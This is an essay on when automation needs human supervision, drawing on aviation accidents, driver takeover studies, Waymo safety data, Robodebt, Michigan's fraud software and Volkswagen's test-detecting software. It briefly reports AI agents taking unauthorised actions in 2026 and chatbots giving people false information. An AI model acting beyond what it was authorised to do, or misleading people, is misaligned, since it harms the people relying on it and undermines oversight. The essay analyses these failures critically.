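Ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The speed readings disagreed, so the autopilot switched off and the flight controls changed to a mode with fewer protections against a pilot's mistakes. The captain had left to rest about eight minutes earlier. The speed on the left-hand display was wrong for only 29 seconds, and the two co-pilots could have kept the aircraft safe by holding a suitable nose angle and engine power until the readings recovered.

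The co-pilot at the controls instead raised the nose, and the aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet and lost speed. A wing that meets the air at too steep an angle stalls, meaning it loses much of its lift, and the pilot has to lower the nose to recover. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but neither co-pilot mentioned it. The aircraft had left its safe operating limits less than a minute after the autopilot switched off. It hit the sea three and a half minutes after that, killing everyone on board.

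The design of the stall warning made recovery harder. When the measured speed fell below 60 knots, the computers treated the readings of the wing's angle to the air as invalid, which silenced the warning even though the stall was getting worse. When the co-pilot later pushed the nose down, which was the right thing to do, the readings became valid again and the warning came back.

Much of this fits Bainbridge's argument. Both co-pilots had done a simulator exercise on unreliable airspeed, but BEA found that neither had any in-flight training at high altitude in the unreliable-airspeed procedure or in flying by hand. The airline's safety planning assumed that a crew would first steady the aircraft and then work out what was wrong. This crew could not work out what was wrong because they had failed to steady the aircraft.

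It is less clear that the pilots had lost a skill. The co-pilot who was flying had 2,936 hours and had qualified on his first Airbus only five years earlier, so he may never have learned to fly a large aircraft by hand at that height. BEA also lists causes that have little to do with practice, including poor sharing of tasks, the shock of the autopilot switching off, and the lack of a clear cockpit display showing that the airspeed readings disagreed.

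### Überlingen

Seven years earlier, a crew caused a disaster by following a person's instructions when a machine's were right. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev with 69 people on board and a Boeing cargo aircraft with two pilots were flying at the same height on crossing paths above southern Germany. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by the German accident investigators BFU, gives a second-by-second account.

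Both aircraft carried a collision-avoidance device that tracks nearby aircraft by radio and predicts when each will be closest. At that height, it gives the crew a spoken instruction about 35 seconds before that point. The two devices coordinate, so when one crew hears "climb", the other hears "descend".

| Seconds before the collision | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | Device warns of traffic | Device warns of traffic |
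| 43 | Controller starts to tell the crew to descend | |
| 36 | Crew begins to descend; device instructs "climb" | Device instructs "descend"; pilot obeys |
| 29 | Controller repeats his order | |
| 22 | | Device instructs a faster descent; pilot obeys |
| 13 | | Crew reports the descent, but the controller does not hear |
| 8 | Device instructs a faster climb; crew keeps descending | |

A co-pilot on the Tupolev who had no official duties pointed out the device's instruction to climb. The commander answered that the controller was guiding them down. The BFU thinks the crew would have obeyed the device if the controller had not spoken first. Their manual prohibited manoeuvres against the device's instructions, but it also described air traffic control as the basic system for avoiding collisions. The crew had also never practised using the device in a simulator, because the simulators for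 that aircraft didn't have one.

The controller in Zurich was also struggling to supervise his equipment. His colleague had gone to rest, as managers had allowed for years, and he was covering two workstations while trying to phone an airport about a late arrival. Maintenance work had disabled the phone lines and a visual alarm that would have warned him about two and a half minutes before the collision. He didn't know that the alarm was off, and nobody else in Zurich noticed. Bainbridge had anticipated this problem by asking who would notice when an alarm system stopped working. A second alarm sounded, but nobody in the room heard it. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the danger on their own screens and tried eleven times to phone him.

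The controller also had less information than the devices provided. He couldn't see their instructions, and he told the Tupolev crew that the other aircraft was on their right when it was on their left. His order might still have worked if the Boeing had stayed level. The two aircraft collided at 34,890 feet, about 1,100 feet below where both had been flying, so the Tupolev would probably have passed underneath.

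If both crews had obeyed their devices, they would also have avoided the collision, according to the BFU conclusion quoted in MiGFlug's *Überlingen*. They collided because one crew obeyed the controller and the other obeyed its device, so a clear rule about which to follow would probably have saved them.

According to MiGFlug, the International Civil Aviation Organization, which sets global standards, changed its rules in November 2003 so that the device's instruction takes precedence over a controller's. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports that Eurocontrol, which coordinates European air traffic, allows exceptions only for basic dangers such as hitting the ground. Under the new rule, pilots must follow the device even when they might most want to use their own judgement. This is right because a crew that overrides the device also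 ruins the other crew's escape.

### When the machine watches the pilot

Some fighter aircraft reverse the usual arrangement. The pilot flies, and an automatic ground-collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS) takes over if the aircraft is about to hit the ground. Hard turns can make a pilot pass out or lose track of which way is up. *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024) attributes 26 per cent of F-16 losses and 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths to flights into the ground.

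The system keeps predicting the aircraft's path and comparing it with a stored map of the terrain. When there is almost no room left to recover, it rolls the wings level, pulls the nose up and returns control to the pilot. Air Combat Command, the part of the US Air Force that runs its fighters, says the system should activate only when necessary, and Defence Blog reports that the pilot can override it.

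Auto GCAS works so well largely because it intervenes only after an alert pilot would already have pulled up. Nearly every intervention therefore corrects a mistake, so the system easily passes the break-even test for a veto. It also doesn't erode the pilot's skill or attention, because the pilot does all the ordinary flying.

*Auto GCAS*, published by F-16 manufacturer Lockheed Martin, credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. EurAsian Times' *F-22 'Disaster Averted'* adds three F-22s, for a total of 15 aircraft. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives a lower and probably older count of 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014.

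These figures come from organisations that built or bought the system, and nobody can prove that an aircraft would have crashed without it. But the case that the system prevented a crash is unusually strong when a jet is diving at the ground with seconds left. In *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor*, Thuloweit describes a save in which the pilot, a trainee, had lost consciousness, so no warning could have helped him.

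The Air Force Research Laboratory also says the system can prevent 98 per cent of such crashes. That is a developer's claim, and it depends on the sensors and the map being right. An automatic manoeuvre based on a false reading can be deadly, as it was on the Boeing 737 MAX.

### Cars that need a watchful driver

A partly automated (Level 2) car steers itself and keeps its distance from the car in front, but the driver must watch the road at all times. In a Level 3 car, the driver may look away but must take over when the car alerts them to.

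In 2017 Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton measured how long 26 drivers in a simulator needed to take back control when there was no emergency. The times ranged from about 2 to 26 seconds. In 2019 Bo Zhang, Joost de Winter and colleagues pooled 129 studies and found an average takeover time of just under three seconds. Drivers were quicker when the situation was urgent and slower when they were holding a phone.

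At 110 kilometres an hour, a car travels more than 90 metres in three seconds and about 800 metres in 26 seconds. The average takeover time is a poor guide because the slowest drivers are the most likely to crash. A driver with both hands on the wheel may also not have understood the situation. In most of these experiments, drivers were told when to take over, but a Level 2 car can make a mistake without warning, so the driver has to notice it first.

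In March 2018 a Tesla on Autopilot, the company's Level 2 system, left its lane in Mountain View, California, and hit a barrier at about 70 miles an hour, killing the driver. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car gave no warning. The system had not detected the driver's hands on the wheel in the six seconds before the crash, and a game was running on his phone.

In the same month, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept changing its classification of her. The woman in the driving seat was supposed to be watching the road, but the board found that she had been looking at her phone and glanced up about a second before the crash.

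NHTSA found the same pattern beyond these two crashes. In 2024, after reviewing hundreds of crashes involving Tesla's Autopilot, it reported on 109 for which it had enough detail. In 59 of them, an attentive driver could have seen the hazard for at least five seconds. The review covers only crashes, so it doesn't show how often drivers stepped in and prevented one. The same year, IIHS reported little evidence that partial automation prevents crashes.

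### Cars with no driver

Waymo, a sister company of Google, runs taxis with nobody in the driving seat. In 2025 Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo published a peer-reviewed study of 56.7 million driverless miles in four American cities. Compared with human drivers in the same areas, Waymo's cars had about 85 per cent fewer crashes that caused a serious injury or death, and about 80 per cent fewer that caused any injury. By late 2025 the company had extended the comparison to 127 million miles, with similar results.

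Waymo's staff produced both comparisons, so the choice of benchmark matters. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who studies automated vehicle safety, has long argued that the average human driver is too low a standard. The average includes drunk drivers and old cars without modern safety equipment, while Waymo's cars are new and well maintained. The injury benchmark also includes an upward adjustment for crashes never reported to the police, and the result depends on its size.

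These objections shrink the gap but probably don't close it. If sober drivers in new cars had only half as many serious crashes as the average driver, an 85 per cent reduction would become a 70 per cent reduction, which is still large. A car with no driver also has one fewer person to injure, which lowers the injury figures, but crashes in which an airbag went off fell by about 80 per cent, and that measure doesn't depend on how many people were inside.

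The comparison is much weaker on deaths, because they are rare. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that it was at least as safe as American drivers, who cause about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Waymo's published mileage in late 2025 was less than half that.

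Driverless cars still need some human help. A Waymo car that can't interpret a scene can send a remote worker a request for advice, though the car keeps driving itself. When a power cut darkened San Francisco's traffic lights in December 2025, so many cars requested confirmation at once that some stopped and blocked streets. This kind of supervision fails more safely than supervision by the driver of a partly automated car, because a car waiting for a remote answer is usually standing still, while a partly automated car is still moving when it needs help.

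### How much better must the machine be?

In 2019 the philosopher John Zerilli and colleagues argued from research like this that, apart from some special cases, an organisation should not use an automated tool for high-stakes decisions unless it is clearly better than a competent person. A poor tool does less harm than one might expect because people stay alert to its mistakes, and a nearly perfect tool hardly needs supervision. Fairly reliable tools are the dangerous ones, because people stop checking them but they still fail often enough to matter.

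The machine's own accuracy matters because a supervisor may miss many of its errors. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a person working alone makes 10 serious errors in 1,000 decisions and a machine makes 20. If a supervisor catches nine out of ten of the machine's errors, as intended, 2 remain. If the supervisor catches only a third, as in Parasuraman's experiment, about 13 remain, which is worse than having no machine. If the machine makes only 4 errors, a supervisor who catches none of them does no damage unless they also overturn right answers.

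Zerilli and colleagues would divide a decision into parts and hand over only those that a machine does almost perfectly. They describe a system planned by New Zealand's accident compensation agency, which handles about 2 million claims a year and accepts about 96 per cent of them. The software approves simple claims, such as a cut that needs stitches, and passes the rest to staff. It cannot refuse a claim, so its mistakes cost the agency money but never deprive an injured person of compensation. Staff decide the remaining claims themselves instead of monitoring the software.

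But the strict rule of waiting until a machine is clearly better allows avoidable errors in the meantime. If a machine makes 8 errors per 1,000 decisions and a person makes 10, using the machine prevents 2 of those errors, even if nobody supervises it. The case for waiting is strongest when the comparison is uncertain or when the machine's failures are likely to be worse than a person's.

Zerilli and colleagues also see promise in catch trials, in which an organisation deliberately creates errors to keep supervisors alert. Bainbridge had warned that raising a machine's failure rate on purpose would make operators distrust it. Airport security software avoids this problem by adding fake weapons to X-ray images of bags, which gives screeners something to find without making the equipment less reliable.

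### Supervisors who succeed

Accident reports are a biased sample, because usually nobody writes a long report when a supervisor notices a fault and deals with it. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) argues that engineers tend to treat the variability of human performance as a defect, although training, procedures and automation would rarely work without it.

BEA's report contains some evidence for this. The investigators compared accounts from crews in 17 other events in which aircraft lost reliable airspeed readings. Those crews rarely used the official procedure, found the situation hard to analyse and often doubted the stall warning. But they survived, and some said they had dealt with the nose angle and engine power before anything else. Their experience shows that a crew can survive without understanding the fault, provided they do something simple and safe first.

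A harder case came in October 2008, when faulty data made the computers of a Qantas Airbus A330 pitch the nose down twice over the Indian Ocean, injuring more than 100 people. The crew had no procedure that fitted the fault, but they regained control and landed at a remote airfield in Western Australia. A fully automatic aircraft with the same fault would have had nobody to correct it.

Supervisors can be worth having, but pilots have advantages that most supervisors lack. They fly at least part of each flight by hand, practise emergencies in simulators, and often have minutes to recover at cruising height. A driver who has been half-watching a motorway for an hour has no training in taking over and only a few seconds to do it.

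Practice is also expensive, and it looks least worthwhile when the machine rarely fails. Bainbridge thought that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, might need the greatest investment in training.

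## When has removing human control made things worse?

The pilots and drivers in the last section's accidents knew that they might have to take over. In several of the best-documented failures of automation, nobody expected to. Pilots of Boeing's newest airliner did not know about the software that was moving its tail, and governments in Australia and Michigan used computers to accuse benefit claimants of owing money without having an official check the files. A person could have prevented some of this harm, but not all of it.

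### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines than earlier 737s and mounted them further forward, which tended to lift the nose when the wing was already meeting the air at a steep angle. Boeing wanted the MAX to handle like the older planes, partly to spare airlines the cost of simulator training. So it added software called MCAS (Manoeuvring Characteristics Augmentation System), which tilted the horizontal part of the tail to push the nose down whenever that angle grew too steep.

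The aircraft had two sensors to measure the angle, but MCAS used only one at a time. Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* quotes the Indonesian accident investigators as writing that this left MCAS "vulnerable to erroneous input from that sensor". On 29 October 2018, the sensor on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down, the captain used a switch to raise it, and a few seconds later MCAS pushed it down again. This happened more than 20 times before the aircraft hit the sea 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board.

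In principle the pilots could have overridden MCAS with two switches that cut power to the motor in the tail. The crew of the same aircraft's previous flight had done that, with an off-duty pilot helping in the cockpit, and landed safely. But they did not record it in the log, so the next crew took off without a warning. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual. According to Airline Ratings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*, Boeing had also followed official guidance in assuming that pilots would respond within three seconds. Congressional investigators later found that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012.

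After a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in October 2018, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) calculated that the fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed MCAS, the software that had repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying and reminded pilots about the switches that turn off the tail's motor. In March 2019 the same fault occurred on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, and the crew used the switches. By then they were flying too fast to move the tail by hand, so they turned the motor back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. All 157 people on board died.

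Congressional investigators blamed the crashes on Boeing's engineers, deception by the company and errors in government oversight (Levin, 2020, *Boeing crashes were the "horrific culmination" of multiple mistakes, House report says*). The crashes cost Boeing billions of dollars, and American airlines could not fly the MAX for 20 months. Before the aircraft returned to service, Boeing changed MCAS to push the nose down only once per event and to compare both sensors, which had been on the aircraft from the start.

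### Qantas Flight 72

More sensors help, but they do not rule out such a fault. The Qantas Airbus that pitched down twice in October 2008 had three independent units measuring the wing's angle to the air, and its computers compared their readings. It was cruising with 315 people on board when one unit began sending false values in short bursts, or spikes.

The Australian Transport Safety Bureau explained the accident in *In-flight upset* (2011). When one sensor reading differed sharply from the other two, the flight computers ignored it and used a remembered value for 1.2 seconds. This dealt with almost every false reading, but a second spike 1.2 seconds after the first could get through. Two minutes after the fault began, the computers pitched the nose down in response to false data. The command lasted less than two seconds but threw almost everyone without a seat belt to the ceiling. At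 least 119 people were hurt, 12 of them seriously.

No pilot could have reacted in time to prevent the first dive. The crew were also reading a stream of warnings, most of them false, and less than three minutes later the aircraft pitched down again, though less sharply. They could still judge that it might happen a third time and that the injured needed a hospital, and they landed 50 minutes after the first dive.

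The ATSB thought it very unlikely that the flaw could have led to anything worse than it did, so the pilots probably did not save the aircraft, but they coped sensibly with a fault that nobody had foreseen. Airbus's reviews, simulations and tests had all missed the flaw, which caused a dive on only this flight in more than 28 million hours of flying. Airbus then rewrote the calculation for the whole fleet. The case is a poor argument against flight computers, which had dealt with bad readings for years.

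### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme produced wrong answers from mostly correct data. From 2015, the Department of Human Services used it to look for welfare overpayments dating back to the 2010–11 financial year. Benefits depended on a person's income in each fortnight, but the tax records showed income only for longer periods, often a whole year. The software spread that total evenly across the fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported.

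Suppose a student works for 13 fortnights at $1,000 each, then claims benefits for the other 13 and truthfully reports no income. Her $13,000 total is correct, but spreading it over the year gives $500 a fortnight, which is wrong for every fortnight and makes her appear to have hidden $500 in each one she spent on benefits. Peter Whiteford, a professor at the Australian National University who later analysed the scheme's data for the public inquiry, warned about this in 2017.

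Staff used to choose the most suspicious mismatches and could ask the employer for the real figures. Under Robodebt, the department sent the claimant a letter instead, and someone who did not reply, or could not find payslips from years earlier, could get a debt calculated from their average income. *Robodebt*, a page by the Australian Greens, a political party that opposed the scheme, gives a peak of 20,000 notices a week. Staff had previously handled about that many cases in a year.

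Many people were in a position to stop Robodebt. Government lawyers advised in 2014 that averaging would need a change in the law, but officials put the advice aside. Appeals tribunal members cancelled individual debts because an average did not prove that anyone owed money, but nobody published those rulings, and the department went on using the average for everyone else. *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, the summary of the inquiry led by Catherine Holmes, concludes that the method was inaccurate and unlawful, and that the government persisted with it until November 2019 despite heavy public criticism by the end of 2016.

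Mortgage Business, a trade publication, reports that the scheme raised $1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people. Some of them had probably been overpaid, so these figures don't show how many debts were wrong, but averaging could not identify who had been overpaid. The government cancelled every debt that relied on averaging, and the Greens cite the commission's estimate that the scheme lost $565 million overall. The commission also heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after the department pursued them for debts.

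### Michigan's fraud software

Michigan's unemployment agency averaged wages in a similar way and also accused claimants of fraud. From October 2013 its software, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), compared benefits with employers' quarterly wage reports. If someone claimed benefits in January and earned $1,300 in a new job in March, MiDAS divided the wages by the 13 weeks of the quarter and treated the person as having earned $100 a week while claiming. This example comes from Judge Alice Batchelder's partial dissent in *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), the Sixth Circuit federal appeals court's decision in a lawsuit by four claimants.

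MiDAS then sent a questionnaire that did not mention fraud. It asked why the person had believed they were entitled to benefits. Answers such as "I needed the money", or no reply within ten days, led to an automatic finding of fraud. Federal investigators found that most of the automatic findings involved people who had not replied. Many of them probably never saw the questionnaire, because MiDAS searched six years back and used whatever address was on file. The penalty was four times the benefits, plus interest. By Batchelder's calculation, a claimant accused of wrongly taking $400 would owe $3,232 after four years.

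The agency stopped the automatic findings in August 2015 and later reviewed them. In *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), it reported reversing 85 per cent of the 40,195 findings that the software had made by itself, and 44 per cent of the 22,589 in cases the software had passed to an investigator. (The 93 per cent error rate that newspapers often quote came from an earlier, smaller review, and Batchelder says others have questioned it.) The agency added that most of the people it cleared had been overpaid but had not meant to cheat. If so, MiDAS often identified a real overpayment but wrongly classified it as fraud.

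The drop from 85 to 44 per cent may partly reflect differences between the two groups of cases, as well as false accusations the investigators prevented. A claimant who answered "Other" on the questionnaire left the automatic process, so the investigators probably saw more of the people who had replied. They also relied on the same averaging of quarterly wages, and human involvement does little good if the person has to apply the faulty rule. The agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), a report from midway through the review, attributes 72 per cent of the reversals in cases with staff involvement to this averaging.

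Claimants had five stages of appeal, but state auditors found that the agency had left more than 90 per cent of calls to the number on its letters unanswered. FOX 17 (2016) reported that the queue for appeal hearings had passed 26,000 cases in April 2015. The Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022) describes how the agency billed Grant Bauserman $19,910 in December 2014. He protested in time, but the agency still took his tax refund in June 2015 and did not declare its findings void until that September.

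The federal judges disagreed about how bad the process was. The majority noted that the four claimants in the case had received notices and a chance to appeal months or years before losing any money. It gave two officials immunity because no earlier case had clearly forbidden such a procedure, but it did not decide whether the procedure was constitutional. Judge Batchelder would have let a jury decide.

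Michigan refunded more than $20.8 million. *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) describes a further $20 million settlement for about 3,000 people. Three of the four claimants in the federal case had gone bankrupt.

### Diesel cars that recognised the test

Volkswagen's software, which controlled diesel emissions fully only during official tests, had good data and did what its programmers intended. Cutting a diesel engine's nitrogen oxides has drawbacks, such as higher fuel use or more wear on the exhaust filter, and the company wanted cars that passed the official test without those drawbacks on the road. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's notice of violation of September 2015, the software recognised the test from the steering wheel position, speed, running time and air pressure. In ordinary driving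 the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

About 11 million Volkswagen cars had software that recognised emissions tests and limited pollution fully only during them. Drivers could not have stopped it because they had no sign that anything was wrong, and regulators were testing in the conditions that the software could recognise. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the difference by measuring the cars' emissions on public roads. Volkswagen pleaded guilty in the United States in 2017 and agreed to pay $4.3 billion in penalties. A 2015 modelling study by Steven Barrett and colleagues, mostly at MIT, estimated that the extra pollution in the United States up to then would cause about 59 early deaths. The estimate excludes the cars in Europe, which had far more of them.

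Volkswagen's emissions cheating can be counted as a loss of human control, even though drivers had not been controlling emissions by hand before. Software let a fairly small group of engineers and managers commit a fraud that would otherwise have required millions of drivers or mechanics to turn the controls down after every test and keep quiet about it.

### The conditions that made it worse

In three of the five cases, the software acted on a figure that nobody had checked against a second source. MCAS used one sensor and ignored the other. The two benefit systems skipped a call to the employer to ask which weeks the person had worked. Those calls take time, and Michigan's agency complained that employers often didn't cooperate, which helps explain why officials wanted to do without them. Much of the saving from automation came from dropping this check, which had made the answers reliable.

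Software also repeats a mistake exactly. Suppose a rule wrongly accuses three people in ten, and the office takes 26 weeks to notice. Staff who handle 400 cases a week would make about 3,100 false accusations in that time, while software that handles 20,000 a week would make 156,000. Clerks would probably not all make the same mistake, and their disagreements might reveal the problem sooner. One correction can remove all of the software's identical errors, as Airbus's did, but only if somebody finds the error and wants to correct it.

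That last point matters because the organisation running the system often gained from its errors. The Australian government had counted on savings from Robodebt, and Batchelder notes that the Michigan agency's operating fund grew by $152 million while it was using MiDAS. Neither fact proves that anyone wanted false accusations, but an agency usually investigates an error faster when it loses money from it than when it gains. A system can also act against its owner's wishes. In 2026 AI developers reported several incidents in which agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by taking actions on computers, did things nobody had authorised.

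Unfamiliar circumstances caused the harm on both Qantas 72 and Air France 447, though on Air France 447 the computers at least returned control to the pilots when the readings disagreed. When designers have not foreseen a fault, a person can sometimes improvise, as the crew did on the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, but that crew had a third pilot to help. The Ethiopian crew knew about the cutout switches and still ran out of time.

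Michigan's figures show that appeals can miss most of an automated system's errors. Only 4,955 fraud cases from the MiDAS period, about 7 per cent of the total, ended in an appeal, and the agency later reversed about 70 per cent of the rest. The software would have looked far better than it was to anyone counting successful appeals. In Australia people did appeal and win, but their victories did not change the rule. *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023), which made 57 recommendations, therefore called for the government to open its algorithms to independent experts and consider giving some body the power to audit automated decisions, as well as for a clear route to review, which some countries already make a legal right.

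### Was it the machine's fault?

Nataliya Ilyushina, an economist at RMIT University in Melbourne, said of Robodebt that "it is not the machine that failed", in RMIT's *Robodebt Royal Commission final report is handed down*. She blamed people who had given software a job beyond its abilities. A lot of evidence supports her. Holmes accused officials of "dishonesty and collusion" in hiding that the scheme was illegal, according to The Daily Aus' *‘Crude and cruel’*. Boeing's managers left MCAS out of the manual, and Volkswagen's engineers wrote their software to cheat. Investigators of the Lion Air crash also found lapses in training and maintenance, according to AVweb's *Faulty Design, Weak Pilot Training and Maintenance Lapses Caused 737 MAX Crash* (2019).

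She is right about who deserves the blame, and this affects the remedy, because better software would not have made those officials honest. But they also chose to take other people out of the process, and the royal commission, quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*, called "removing the human element" a key factor in the harm. A clerk who has to sign a debt notice can see that a student's income wasn't spread evenly over the year, and can say so. The commission also recommended better ways for front-line staff to report problems to managers, which suggests that speaking up had not been enough.

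### Compared with what?

Failures like these are weak evidence against automation if the people it replaced failed more often. Governments don't hold royal commissions on payroll systems that work, so a list of scandals doesn't show how often automated systems fail.

The 737 MAX had a clearly worse safety record than earlier 737s, which flew without MCAS. The earlier planes had about one fatal crash in several million flights, while the MAX had two in under two years, with fewer than 400 aircraft in service. By contrast, the automation involved in Qantas 72 has a very good record, with a single dive in 28 million flight hours and no deaths.

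The benefit systems are harder to judge because the old methods had serious faults too. Michigan Public's *Audit uncovers costly mistakes and fraud at unemployment office* (2011) reported that before MiDAS the agency had missed about $260 million in overpayments and fraud. In the year to September 2016, after the automatic findings had ended, judges still reversed or changed 41 per cent of the agency's decisions that reached them on appeal. People appeal only decisions they object to, so this is weak evidence about the rest, but staff clearly made mistakes. Years after Michigan had returned fraud decisions to humans, Michigan Public (2021) reported that the agency had paid up to $8.5 billion in probably fraudulent claims during the pandemic. The agency had also blocked an estimated $43.7 billion, and offices across the country were facing record numbers of claims, so the loss can't be attributed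 to the lack of automation.

These figures mostly measure money the state lost by trusting people too much. MiDAS instead accused people falsely, which usually cost the accused more than a missed overpayment cost the state. In Batchelder's example, missing a $400 overpayment would cost the state $400, while a false finding of fraud would cost the claimant $3,232, about eight times as much. Ignoring any deterrent effect, the software would have needed at least eight correct findings for every false one to do more good than harm. The agency's review upheld 15 per cent of the automatic findings, or nearly six false ones for every correct one. MiDAS could have been an improvement only if the old process had accused people just as carelessly, but the auditors' complaint in 2011 was that that process had let too many people off.

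## Are there reasons to keep control even when the outcome is worse?

If Michigan's fraud software had worked well and led to fewer false accusations than the staff it replaced, some claimants would still have complained that nobody had listened to them, and some lawyers that nobody could be held responsible for the remaining mistakes. Philosophers and judges have made arguments of this kind, and better software does not resolve them. But the arguments have to justify any extra errors that come with human control, because somebody has to live with those errors.

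### Running one's own life

John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that a person with some common sense and experience does best to live in their own way, simply "because it is his own mode". Suppose a program chose a woman's job, home town and husband, and each choice turned out slightly better than hers would have been. She would still have had little part in deciding what kind of life she led.

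Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, uses the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit's distinction between opting for a future and drifting into one. People opt when they face a large, hard-to-reverse choice and make it their own, and drift when habit or procedure carries them along. The value of opting doesn't depend on how things turn out, since someone can drift into a happy life or opt for a painful one. Ji worries that AI systems make drifting look like opting. A student might take the top-ranked course on a list without asking what the ranking is based on, and feel that the choice was entirely their own.

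Ji's most vivid example is a security guard in Guangdong who wrote poems. A chatbot praised the poems, promised him a publishing contract and sent him to a meeting that never took place. But the chatbot told him falsehoods, and the outcome was bad by any standard, so the case is poor evidence that control matters when outcomes are good.

Mill's argument hardly applies to most of the decisions that people hand over. Letting a computer set the fuel mixture doesn't make anyone's life less their own. People also drifted into the family trade or the nearest university long before AI, and a good forecast of what a job is like can help someone make an informed choice.

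The argument is much stronger for choices in which people are still working out what they want. A program can estimate someone's chance of qualifying as a doctor, but, as Ji points out, they can't learn from it what it would mean to become the person who lives that life. It is also hard to show that the program's answer is better, because the only person who can judge the result will have been changed by the choice.

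### Skills that come from doing things oneself

In *The Glass Cage* (2014), Nicholas Carr describes Inuit hunters around Igloolik in northern Canada, who had learned over generations to cross snow and sea ice by reading the wind, the drifts and the stars. Satellite navigation made travel easier, but younger hunters began to set out without the old knowledge, and a frozen receiver or a flat battery could leave them lost. Carr thinks that, besides a backup, they lose the knowledge of the land that hunters used to gain by finding their own way.

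Matthew Crawford, a political philosopher and motorcycle mechanic, makes a related argument about character in *Shop Class as Soulcraft* (2009). He complains that some Mercedes cars no longer had a dipstick, so owners could not check the oil and had to wait for a warning. Crawford thinks that people who repair things learn to submit to a standard outside themselves, because a motorcycle either starts or doesn't, regardless of the mechanic's excuses. In *Why We Drive* (2020), he applies this to driving, where people have to anticipate and trust one another.

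Measured losses of skill are more uneven than Carr's account suggests, as simulator tests of airline pilots showed. In a 2018 paper on AI assistants, the philosopher John Danaher treated the worry about lost skills as a reason for care, not a decisive objection. People have always handed mental work to notebooks, secretaries and maps, usually so they can think about something else. Losing a skill matters most when the person will need it without the tool, or when doing the task was valuable in itself.

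People can also keep a skill without using it at work. People still sail, long after steamships replaced sailing ships, because they enjoy it. Someone who loves map-reading can navigate without GPS, and a doctor who enjoys reading scans unaided can practise on old ones, where a mistake harms no patient.

This reply works better for individuals than for groups. Each young hunter may gain by using the receiver, but if they all do, in forty years nobody will be left to teach the old method, even though no single hunter decided to give it up. The same could happen to any profession whose beginners learn on the easy cases, since those are automated first.

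### Someone to hold responsible

When a person makes a bad decision, the victim can demand an explanation, an apology or punishment. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias described a "responsibility gap" for machines that learn. Such a machine may do something its makers could not foresee and its operator could not prevent, so it seems unfair to blame either. Having a person approve each decision appears to close the gap, because there is then somebody to blame.

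The law can often assign responsibility for a decision even when no human controlled it. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about discounts for bereaved travellers. The airline argued in effect that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but the tribunal held that the company was responsible for everything on its website.

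Keeping a person in charge can also put the blame in the wrong place. After an Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, prosecutors said in 2019 that they had no basis to charge the company. The woman in the driver's seat pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She deserved some blame for looking at her phone, but Uber had given her a supervising job that people do badly. Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash.

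The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, also warns against making convenient scapegoats of the people who supervise automated systems. In *TechDispatch #2/2025*, a paper on human oversight of automated decisions, the EDPS says that if a controller misses an alert, investigators should ask why there were so many alerts to manage before they ask why the controller didn't act.

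Some victims want an answer from a person more than they want compensation from a company. The people best placed to give that answer are usually those who chose the system and could have switched it off, and investigators found such people at Boeing and in the Australian government. The need for someone to blame is therefore a good reason to name the official or manager who puts a system into use. It is a reason to have someone supervise every case only if that supervisor can affect the result.

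### Being judged by a person

Someone who is about to lose a job or a benefit may want to explain their side to a person who can understand it, which lawyers often describe as a matter of dignity. A human decision-maker can ask whether the rule fits this case at all, instead of treating the person as a member of a group with certain recorded features, as a formula does. Reuben Binns, a computer scientist at Oxford, argued in 2020 that this kind of individual justice needs human judgement.

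There is evidence that people value a hearing for its own sake. In a 1990 experiment by Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley, students worked towards a target set by an experimenter. Some could comment before the experimenter fixed the target, some could comment only afterwards, when they could no longer change it, and some could not comment at all. Students who commented beforehand thought the procedure fairest, followed by those who commented afterwards and then those who could not comment. Unfortunately, this also shows that an organisation can make people feel more fairly treated by giving them a hearing that has no effect.

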